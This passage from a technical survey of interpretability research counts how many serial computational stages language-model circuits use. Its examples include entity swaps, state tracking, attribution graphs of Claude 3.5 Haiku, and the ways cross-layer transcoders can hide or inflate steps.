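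The study's other task does involve a different number of stages. The network sees an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and has to complete a new example. Earlier work on pretrained language models had found three kinds of heads that act in sequence. The first kind converts tokens into abstract symbols, the second applies the rule to the symbols, and the third converts the result back into a token. Li and Webb found only the first kind in their small transformers, which then select the right token by gradually rotating the activations at the last position. This makes two functional stages instead of three, although the second is spread over several layers. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads develop only when training includes a greater variety of rules.

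### One swap

Everything so far concerns pairs that stay the same. Oh and Demberg (2026) studied pairs that change in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. Their prompts put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then give an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R. The model must then work out what Box R contains.

A model could rewrite its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads the instruction, or it could keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when it answers. In the second case, it starts with Box R's binding ID, replaces it with Box S's, and fetches the object that originally had that ID.

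The evidence favours the second method. Information about the sock reaches the answer from the sentence that first mentions it, without passing through an updated box. Oh and Demberg also replaced activations at the full stop after the swap instruction. This should have changed the answers about every box if the model had already updated them all there, but it had only a limited effect on the box in question. Replacing activations just before the answer had a much stronger effect for all three boxes.

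Path patching revealed a chain of up to five groups of heads:

1. A head at the box's original mention writes down which box it is.
2. A second head passes this information along through the swap instruction (value composition).
3. A third uses it to find the other box in the swap (query composition).
4. A fourth copies the new binding ID to the last token (value composition).
5. A fifth uses the ID to find "sock" and copies it into the output (query composition).

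After the researchers removed heads that contributed little, only Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B had any left for the first step. The longest path therefore has five heads in those two models and four in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B. The Gemma-2-9B circuit has 38 of the model's 672 heads. It chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

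The swap circuit has about as many heads in series as the Llama-7B circuit for unchanging boxes, but it has two links through a query instead of one. If we merge the heads linked by value composition in both circuits, the box circuit has two functional stages and the swap circuit has three, so by this count a swap adds one serial stage.

Oh and Demberg may have missed other groups. They used the Llama-7B circuit as a guide and ran five rounds of path patching, each of which could find one more group further back, so they would not have found a sixth group.

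### Many updates

A text can describe dozens of changes, and each might add a stage. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on sequences of up to 100 reorderings of three or five objects. The models had to give the final order. They could do this in three basic ways:

- Apply the updates one at a time, which takes a layer for each.
- Combine them all in a fixed number of layers, however many there are. This is possible for three objects but probably not for five.
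- Combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on.

The third way, an associative scan, works because the grouping doesn't affect the result: $a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$. After $l$ rounds, the activations at position $t$ represent the combined effect of the last $2^l$ updates,

$$h_{t,l}=a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t .$$

Seven rounds therefore cover 100 updates, and doubling the number of updates adds one round. Sanford and colleagues proved a similar reduction in serial steps for chains of lookups.

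The trained models showed the pattern expected of a scan. Li and colleagues changed the first update in a sequence and restored the original activations, in a single layer, from the start of the text up to some position. In later layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to recover the original answer, as if each layer doubled the distance that information had travelled. Some models also used a shortcut: their early layers computed whether the number of exchanges was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and the models used a scan to choose among the remaining ones. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the step-by-step method or the fully parallel one. They caution that these patterns are necessary for a scan but don't prove that the models use one.

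The models used a scan even for three objects, where a fixed number of layers is enough. A scan needs more layers as the number of updates grows, but at 100 updates it can still need fewer than a fixed-depth method. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a construction in which an idealised transformer needs eight layers to keep a running total modulo a prime number. Tracking three objects takes two such totals, so this construction would use 16 layers, while a scan handles 100 updates in seven. A more compact fixed-depth construction may exist.

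How much depth is needed also depends on the kind of update. The same paper sorts updates into four levels, using assignments to variables in a computer program as examples:

| Update | Example | Layers an idealised transformer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | x is 4 | One is enough |
| Overwrite a value | x is now 2 | One is enough for a single variable |
| Change a value using itself | add 3 to x | A fixed number |
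| Exchange values | swap x and y | No fixed number is enough in general, if a standard conjecture holds |

Overwriting is easy because a single attention head can find the latest value, which is the only one that matters. Exchanging is harder because every earlier exchange can affect the result. The paper also tested recent Gemini, Claude and GPT models on long sequences. They did well on the first two levels, but on the other two they got worse as the sequences got longer, and they scored close to zero on the hardest problems. These results are consistent with a limit on serial steps, though long texts can also cause errors for other reasons.

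Ordinary descriptions of change often belong to the easier levels because they name the object that moves. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", mainly in CodeLlama-13B. They trained simple classifiers on the activations at the last token to predict the state of the boxes. The classifiers predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%), but they predicted which box held each mentioned object with less than 30% accuracy. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep a record of all the boxes as it reads.

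Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers all the relevant instructions in parallel at the end. It doesn't seem to work through the changes to one box layer by layer, since the box's earlier contents should then be easiest to read in earlier layers, and they weren't. The "put" instruction uses the same four groups of heads as the Llama-7B circuit, though some of the heads differ, so each added object adds a parallel lookup but no new stage.

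The model handles "remove" differently, by marking the object's token with a tag that later makes the object a less likely answer. The tag applies to the object in every box, so the model doesn't have to check where the object was, but this leads to predictable mistakes. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0, the instruction has no effect, and the model should still list the hat in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left the object out in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag brought the object back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's.

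The order of instructions also causes errors. When the text described removing an object and then putting it into another box, CodeLlama-13B left the object out 62% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B did so only 1% of the time, so it must somehow take order into account. It might do this without a longer chain, for example by giving more weight to the latest instruction about an object.

Tang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Li and colleagues because their instructions name the objects. A model can collect everything the text states about the watch without knowing where the watch was before. "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" doesn't name any objects, so the model has to follow the boxes. With several such swaps in a row, the chain would grow by one stage per swap if the model followed them one at a time, or by one stage each time the number of swaps doubled if it combined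 them in pairs. Oh and Demberg's tests can't show which of these happens, because any second swap in their prompts was a distractor that didn't affect the answer.

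## Attribution graphs: multi-step paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To find the circuits for names, docstrings, years and boxes, researchers chose a task, wrote many similar prompts and searched for the components that mattered. An attribution graph starts from a single prompt and can reveal steps that nobody thought to test for. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues described how to build the graphs, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

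### How researchers build a graph

The method has six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers, to stand in for the model's MLPs. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
2. Run the model on one prompt with the features in place of the MLPs. Hold the attention patterns at the values they have in the original model, along with the factors that rescale the activations, and add error nodes to make up for whatever the features get wrong.
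3. Calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later one. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the influences on a feature simply add up. The total input to feature $t$ is $h_t=\sum_s a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
4. Prune the graph to the nodes and connections that most affect the predicted token. The default setting removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
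5. Label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them, then group features with similar roles by hand.
6. Inhibit or inject a group of features in the original model, and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

With the error nodes included, the substitute's output on the prompt exactly matches the original model's, but the two may still use different steps. Without the error nodes, the substitute for an 18-layer research model agreed with the original's top prediction on only 50% of prompts, in a set that left out the easiest ones. The transcoder's average error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs was about 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Haiku.

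Ameisen and colleagues also changed activations in both the substitute and the original to see whether the effects matched. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged further with each layer after that, so a graph is better evidence for a single link than for a long chain. The interventions in step 6 fix the features' effects over a range of layers, so any change within that range automatically agrees with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

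The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Ameisen and colleagues also say they focused on prompts where the interesting computation isn't in where the heads attend. The method would therefore be poorly suited to the IOI circuit, where several heads matter because they influence where other heads attend.

### From Dallas to Austin

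Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains both a two-step route, in which the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, and a direct route, which uses a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

On the longer route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The route from "Dallas" passes through three groups of features, but the first only identifies a word in the prompt, so there are two functional stages, finding the state and finding its capital. The "capital" branch runs in parallel and adds no stage.

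Several connections skip a step. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features also raise the logit of "Austin" directly, and "Dallas" features connect directly to "Austin" features without going through "Texas". A late feature counteracts all of these connections by lowering the logit of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word, much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model produced other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model produce something other than a capital. These results are consistent with two branches, one through "Texas" and one through "say a capital", that meet late.

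The best evidence for the Texas step comes from replacing it with another state. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and took the "California" features from it. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the direct shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin", but the "California" features overrode it. The method also worked with places that aren't US states, though the features for some had to be activated more strongly. Because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the features, the experiment doesn't show how much each route normally contributes.

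Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker open model, takes the same two steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint study by several laboratories, that it activates "Texas" and then "say Austin", and that it also has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. To test how general this is, Patel, Zhang and Hu gave Gemma-2-2B 100 questions of this kind in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), half about US states and half about countries, and used a second language model to group the features. The second model found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases, and in two of the other three it missed features that were present. Suppressing the intermediate group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activation made that answer more likely, including on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

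The two steps also appear in graphs made from a model's own neurons, so they don't seem to be an artefact of the transcoder. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a graph for Llama 3.1 8B. When they intervened on a cluster of neurons labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with 93.4% probability, so it had apparently completed the first step but not the second.

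### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. But the graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines:

1. Features active at "it" activate features for rhyming sounds such as "eet" and "it".
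2. At the line break, these activate features for possible end words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Just before the last word, the "rabbit" features activate "say rabbit" features, which raise the logit of "rabbit".

This makes three functional stages: finding the sound, choosing candidate words and producing one of them. The candidates are active in parallel.

The "rabbit" features also influence the words in between. In the graph for "like", they activate features for comparisons, which make phrases such as "like a" more likely. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

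Writing the line therefore takes several forward passes. One pass selects candidate end words, and each later pass uses them to help choose the next word. Since each written word becomes input to the next pass, writing the whole line can involve more serial steps than a single pass allows.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the timing by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" at one token after another. The prediction for the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other half, or Haiku may not always plan.

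#### Rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 985 opening lines.

The larger models rhymed more than half the time, but they used a different circuit from Haiku's. They do little planning at the start of the second line. Towards its end, "near end of line" features make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound, which then influences the choice of word. This circuit also has about three functional stages (detecting that the line is ending, retrieving the sound and choosing a word), but most of the computation happens shortly before the rhyme.

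When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words the models wrote after the replacement didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", around a word it was about to use.

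Planning is clearer in the same models when it involves a single word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct next word is "an", because "accountant" follows it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description activates "accountant" features, these activate features for the article, and those raise the logit of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the "accountant" features, the effect was much weaker if they froze all other features, so the "accountant" features act largely through the later ones. This is good evidence for two functional stages in series, because the experiment separates the direct route from the indirect one.

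Other studies disagree about how much happens at the line break. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe circuits that resemble Haiku's. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, and these did well in larger models but not in smaller ones. A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so this result doesn't show that the line break is part of the circuit.

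*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested this directly in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and couldn't reproduce the result reported for Haiku. Injecting a word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B made the new line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the line did not go on to rhyme with it. Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the preceding rhyme word. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The activations from the two poems differed, so the line break contained some information about the rhyme word, but the model made no detectable use of it for the next rhyme.

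The replacement left the original rhyme word in the text, so the model could still attend to it, as the Qwen-3 models do. Jacopin thinks the result limits the finding rather than refutes it, since planning may appear only in larger models. The use of a different search method to find the features can't explain the result of the replacement experiment, which used no features. For now, the evidence that a model chooses a line's last word before starting the line is much stronger for Haiku than for open models.

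### Adding 36 and 59

When people add 36 and 59 on paper, they usually add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The tens have to wait for the ones. Haiku uses separate routes that don't wait for each other:

- On the last-digit route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for this combination, which activates "sum ends in 5".
- On the rough-size route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a lookup feature for that combination, which activates "sum is near 92".

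The routes meet at features for sums ending in 95. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the model can get the exact answer without carrying. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third route with intermediate precision. After the features that identify the two numbers, the longest route has three functional stages: looking up the combination, finding a property of the sum, and merging the routes. Other routes are shorter because the last-digit lookup features also directly raise the logits of numbers with the right ending.

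When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the 1. This explanation does not reliably show how many steps the model took or in what order.

Interventions confirmed that the routes are largely separate. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 weakened the whole last-digit route but left most of the rough-size route intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

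#### Why the lookup needs its own step

Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a model can't go straight from the two numbers to a general feature for their sum. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose its total input for the numbers $a$ and $b$ is $u(a)+v(b)$. Then

$$[u(1)+v(4)]+[u(2)+v(3)]=[u(1)+v(3)]+[u(2)+v(4)].$$

Suppose a "sum is 5" feature adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is above a threshold. It should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the contributions from those two pairs add up to the same amount as the contributions from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if both correct pairs are above the threshold, at least one of the incorrect pairs must be too. Lookup features for particular combinations solve the problem, because a later feature can collect all the combinations that give 5. The argument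 holds only if no earlier step combines the two numbers.

#### A bag or a graph of heuristics

Haiku's method resembles one that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) had already reported in four open models. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, this circuit alone recovered an average of 96% of the full model's performance across the four basic operations.

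About 200 neurons in each of these later layers (roughly 1.5% of the total) are enough. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them each raise the logit of 158 slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of only 29 percentage points, from 95%, because the other rules still raised the right answer's logit.

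The rules in a bag of heuristics have no order, so this account needs only two functional stages, fetching the numbers and applying the rules, as in the greater-than circuit. Ameisen and colleagues instead describe Haiku's method as a "graph of heuristics", because some rules use the results of others. The two accounts overlap, since Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers, and these often pass information to later neurons instead of promoting an answer. Their main experiments removed groups of neurons, which shows that the neurons matter but doesn't show the order in which they act.

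The lookup stage may be partly an artifact of the transcoder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition don't recover this structure and show separate lookup features. Transcoder training favours features that are rarely active, so it can split a smooth representation into many narrow features. If this happens in Haiku, the separate routes may still be real, because interventions in the original model support them. The number of steps within each route would be less certain.

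### Longer chains and wider ones

Haiku reuses its addition features in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, it has to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year of publication, 1995. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Features for a founding year around 1960 and for one ending in 0 feed into the same kind of circuit that adds 36 and 59. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

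This chain adds a functional stage to the three in simple addition, because the model has to recall roughly when the journal began before it can use that date in a sum. Haiku also has to recognise that the text calls for addition, and Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it does this.

A medical example mainly adds parallel paths rather than serial steps. In the prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and Haiku has to name one more symptom to check for. It suggests visual disturbances. In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms together activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that isn't mentioned in the prompt. These activate features for other signs of the condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine. Some of the symptoms also activate features for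 gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

As in the Dallas example, the graph has two functional stages after the features that describe the patient. The first finds the diagnosis, and the second finds another symptom of it. We could count a third stage for interpreting the readings, since the prompt gives the blood pressure only as numbers. Inhibiting the preeclampsia features made Haiku suggest decreased appetite, a common symptom of the bile duct disorders, so that diagnosis was available as an alternative.

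For almost every prompt they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths, often of different lengths. In many pruned graphs, the last token had features in all layers, while earlier tokens had them only in early layers. This suggests that Haiku often retrieves information from the earlier text in its early layers and does most of the remaining computation at the last token.

### Counting groups of features

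A stage in these graphs is a group of features that a person considered similar, so its size and boundaries depend on that person's judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) compares two groupings for the prompt about Dallas in Gemma-2-2B. In a public graph, someone had sorted 22 features into 5 groups by hand, while the paper's automatic method sorted 458 features into 8.

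Patel and colleagues made a similar comparison on 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the averages per graph.

| Method | Features in groups | Groups | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| Automatic, all features, no final clean-up | 250.1 | 11.1 | 24.3 |

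Including far more features adds few groups, because most of the extra features join existing ones. The number of groups therefore looks fairly stable, but it doesn't measure how many steps happen in series. The automatic method ignores each feature's layer and token, and which features influence which, so it can put features that act one after another in the same group.

Grouping by hand can also hide serial steps, because Ameisen and colleagues generally prefer groups whose members activate one another. The neuron graph for Llama 3.1 8B has a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", which seems to merge the city and the state. Someone counting only clusters could miss the first of the two steps that the other Dallas graphs show. The kind of transcoder also affects path length.

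Stage counts from attribution graphs aren't directly comparable to counts that include attention heads. In an attribution graph, the heads that move information between tokens are part of the connections, so fetching a number or a name doesn't appear as a stage. The greater-than circuit has two functional stages, fetching and comparing, but an attribution graph would show only the comparing. The two stages in the Dallas example leave out whatever the heads do to bring "Texas" to the last token, so the Dallas circuit could be deeper than the greater-than circuit even though both counts are two.

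Analysing the same circuit with both methods would give a fairer comparison. Goodfire came close to this by tracing the greater-than task in GPT-2 small with a cross-layer transcoder. Many of the features were narrow. One, for example, affects the answer only for start years between 6 and 14. A complete account would therefore probably need many similar features working in parallel. But Goodfire did not group the features, so its graph has no stages to compare with the chain of one head and four MLPs.

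## Errors that make a circuit look shallower or deeper than it is

The measured depth of a circuit depends partly on the substitute model that researchers use to trace it. Ameisen and colleagues traced the same 18-layer research model with two kinds of substitute. They found a mean path length of 2.3 connections with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer.

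On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 in which every feature represents Copenhagen. In the cross-layer graph, the only Copenhagen features are in layer 1, since these can write directly to all later layers. If the later features only maintain or amplify the signal, leaving them out just removes repetition, as we do when we merge components into functional stages. It also makes tracing easier, because researchers can't follow a long chain back past a link for which the per-layer transcoder lacks a feature.

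But the Copenhagen chain may be more than repetition. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so it leaves out real interactions if the model itself works this way. The per-layer mean of 3.7 is therefore probably inflated by some repetition, while the cross-layer mean of 2.3 may omit steps that the model takes.

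### A two-step network that looks like one step

To find out whether cross-layer transcoders can hide real steps, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network whose depth they knew. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 or −1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer has four neurons:

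$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron,

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. It needs the first layer's results, so the network takes two steps.

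Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, it never activated a second-layer feature and instead used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each activated when one of the XORs was false. A graph built from this transcoder would run from the inputs to the answer in one step. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the network perfectly, but their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

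The lookup table works because one feature can recognise a complete input. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and 0 for the other 15 combinations of 1 and −1.

The sparsity penalty makes this shortcut cheap. Training penalises each active feature according to the length of all its output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

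$$\sqrt{1^2+\cdots+1^2}=\sqrt{N}.$$

Separate features for the same $N$ layers would have a total length of $N$. For 16 layers, the total length is 4 for the single feature and 16 for the separate ones. Some transcoders limit the number of active features instead of penalising their outputs, so the extra output vectors don't count against the limit. A shallow substitute usually needs more features in total than a deep one, but this need not discourage the shortcut, because the penalty applies only to features that are active at the same time. Only about two of the eight were active on a typical input.

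Researchers raised several objections to the result online. One wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder and the network give different answers, since an inaccurate account matters most when it leads to wrong predictions. Such inputs are easy to find for a four-detector lookup table like the one above. If $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the network outputs 1 and the lookup table outputs 0. Lange and colleagues replied that two circuits can work differently even if they agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do.

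The correct count is two, because this network takes two steps to compute the function, even though the transcoder uses only one. Another objection was that this difference may not matter because a single layer could compute the function, but that concerns how much depth the function requires.

### Signs of collapse in language models

Lange and colleagues compared the number of active features in each layer of GPT-2 small. With cross-layer transcoders, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. With per-layer transcoders trained in the same way, the numbers were similar across layers. We would expect this difference if the cross-layer transcoders' early features take over work from later layers.

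In Gemma-2-2B, the measured contributions of features to the top prediction were spread fairly evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders, but came almost entirely from layers 0 and 1 with a cross-layer transcoder. Different teams trained the two kinds of transcoder, so other differences in training may explain some of the gap.

Another example is the prediction of "sell" in the MIT licence, a standard software licence that contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of late features promotes forms of the word "sell", and another activates on a list of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that tense. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the second group. Its output features connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which suggests that the model has simply memorised the text.

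The present-tense features seem to be part of the model. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence that the model couldn't have memorised. One commenter thought the example showed only that the transcoder had missed a feature in one case. Lange and colleagues replied that their theory predicts such omissions and that they were working on more examples.

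They caution that the result may not extend to cases with far more than 16 possible inputs, where a lookup table may be impractical, which would force a transcoder to keep the intermediate steps. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence text, so the per-layer transcoder could show structure that the model lacks. Their analysis also leaves out attention.

A larger model shows a less extreme pattern. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. They allowed a total of 360 active features per token, and the split among layers was learned during training. Layer 3 received 13.8 features, more than its difficulty would suggest, but layer 16 received the most, 14.4, and the last layer received only 0.9. Earlier features partly reproduce the outputs of the last layers, so a cross-layer graph of this model may be more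 likely to miss late steps than middle ones.

Per-layer transcoders can also get a mechanism wrong. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input number separately. When a single example made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole example, although the layer doesn't treat it specially. The error disappeared when training also penalised differences in how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. Because a per-layer transcoder replaces one layer at a time, this kind of error is more likely to misrepresent a step than to skip a later one.

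### Cutting the handoff between layers

Lange and colleagues propose a test that can tell a real second step from a repeated signal. It blocks only the information that an earlier layer passes to a later one. For two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ that each add their output to the residual stream, the test replaces

$$f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x \quad\text{with}\quad f_1(x)+f_0(x)+x .$$

Cutting the connection from the first layer to the second still lets the first layer's output reach the end, but the second layer can't use it. The behaviour should survive if both layers were contributing to the same feature independently, and fail if the second layer was computing something new from an intermediate result. In the XOR network, cutting this connection leaves $i$ at 0 for every input, so the answer is never true.

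Amplification is harder to classify, because the later layer does read the earlier one's output, and cutting the connection between them leaves a weaker version of the same signal. It helps to also compare the directions in which the two layers write to the residual stream. If the directions are nearly the same, the later layer is probably amplifying. If they are nearly at right angles, the later layer is transforming something distinct that the earlier one computed.

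Lange and colleagues applied the cut only to their toy network, where every value has its own dimension. In a language model, features overlap, so removing one cleanly is difficult, and other components may compensate, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit. Researchers can still compare graphs from both kinds of transcoder and use path patching to test the links that differ. They can also avoid trained substitutes by building the graph from the model's own MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, a related kind of trained substitute. A graph of neurons can't absorb a later layer's work into an earlier one, though it can still contain long runs of repetition.

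Changing how transcoders are trained might reduce the problem. Lange and colleagues suggest either penalising each output vector separately, so that a feature writing to $N$ layers incurs $N$ penalties, or letting features write only to the next few layers. A commenter who had briefly tried the first idea on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

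### Steps that decide where to look

Standard attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attended to a particular position. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The standard graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction and omits the computation that finds the right name.

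Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to recover such steps. A head's match score between two positions depends on the vectors $x_q$ and $x_k$ there. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$x_q^{\top}W x_k=\sum_{i,j} q_i^{\top}W k_j+\cdots ,$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the contributions of single features and the dots stand for bias and error terms. The largest terms indicate which features made the head attend where it did.

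For "Aunt Sally", this reveals an induction circuit with two matches in series, which the original graph had shown as a single connection. At the first "Sally", heads attend to a title before a first name and copy information from "Aunt", so that "Sally" carries features for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, and copy "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features only where the second group of heads uses them as keys, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

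A graph can also omit a whole functional stage. When Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B", and the original graph links the "B" in the question directly to the answer. The new method shows that heads attend to the option with features that mark it as correct. The model therefore has to work out that 1945 is correct before the heads can attend to option B, which adds at least one functional stage. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace that stage in detail because error nodes obscured its inputs.

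One step in an attention pattern can also replace two steps that a person would expect. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together. Other heads attend from "red" to "banana" because those two don't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Haiku first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the one in the question, so a circuit inferred from that two-step method would be too deep.

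One connection in a standard graph can also stand for several heads in a row, so counting connections can understate depth. The number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues placed features at every layer of the residual stream, which limits each connection to a single layer. Counting connections in these graphs overstates depth, because a feature that merely persists from layer 3 to layer 13 adds ten connections. Their path lengths therefore aren't comparable with the figures of 2.3 and 3.7.
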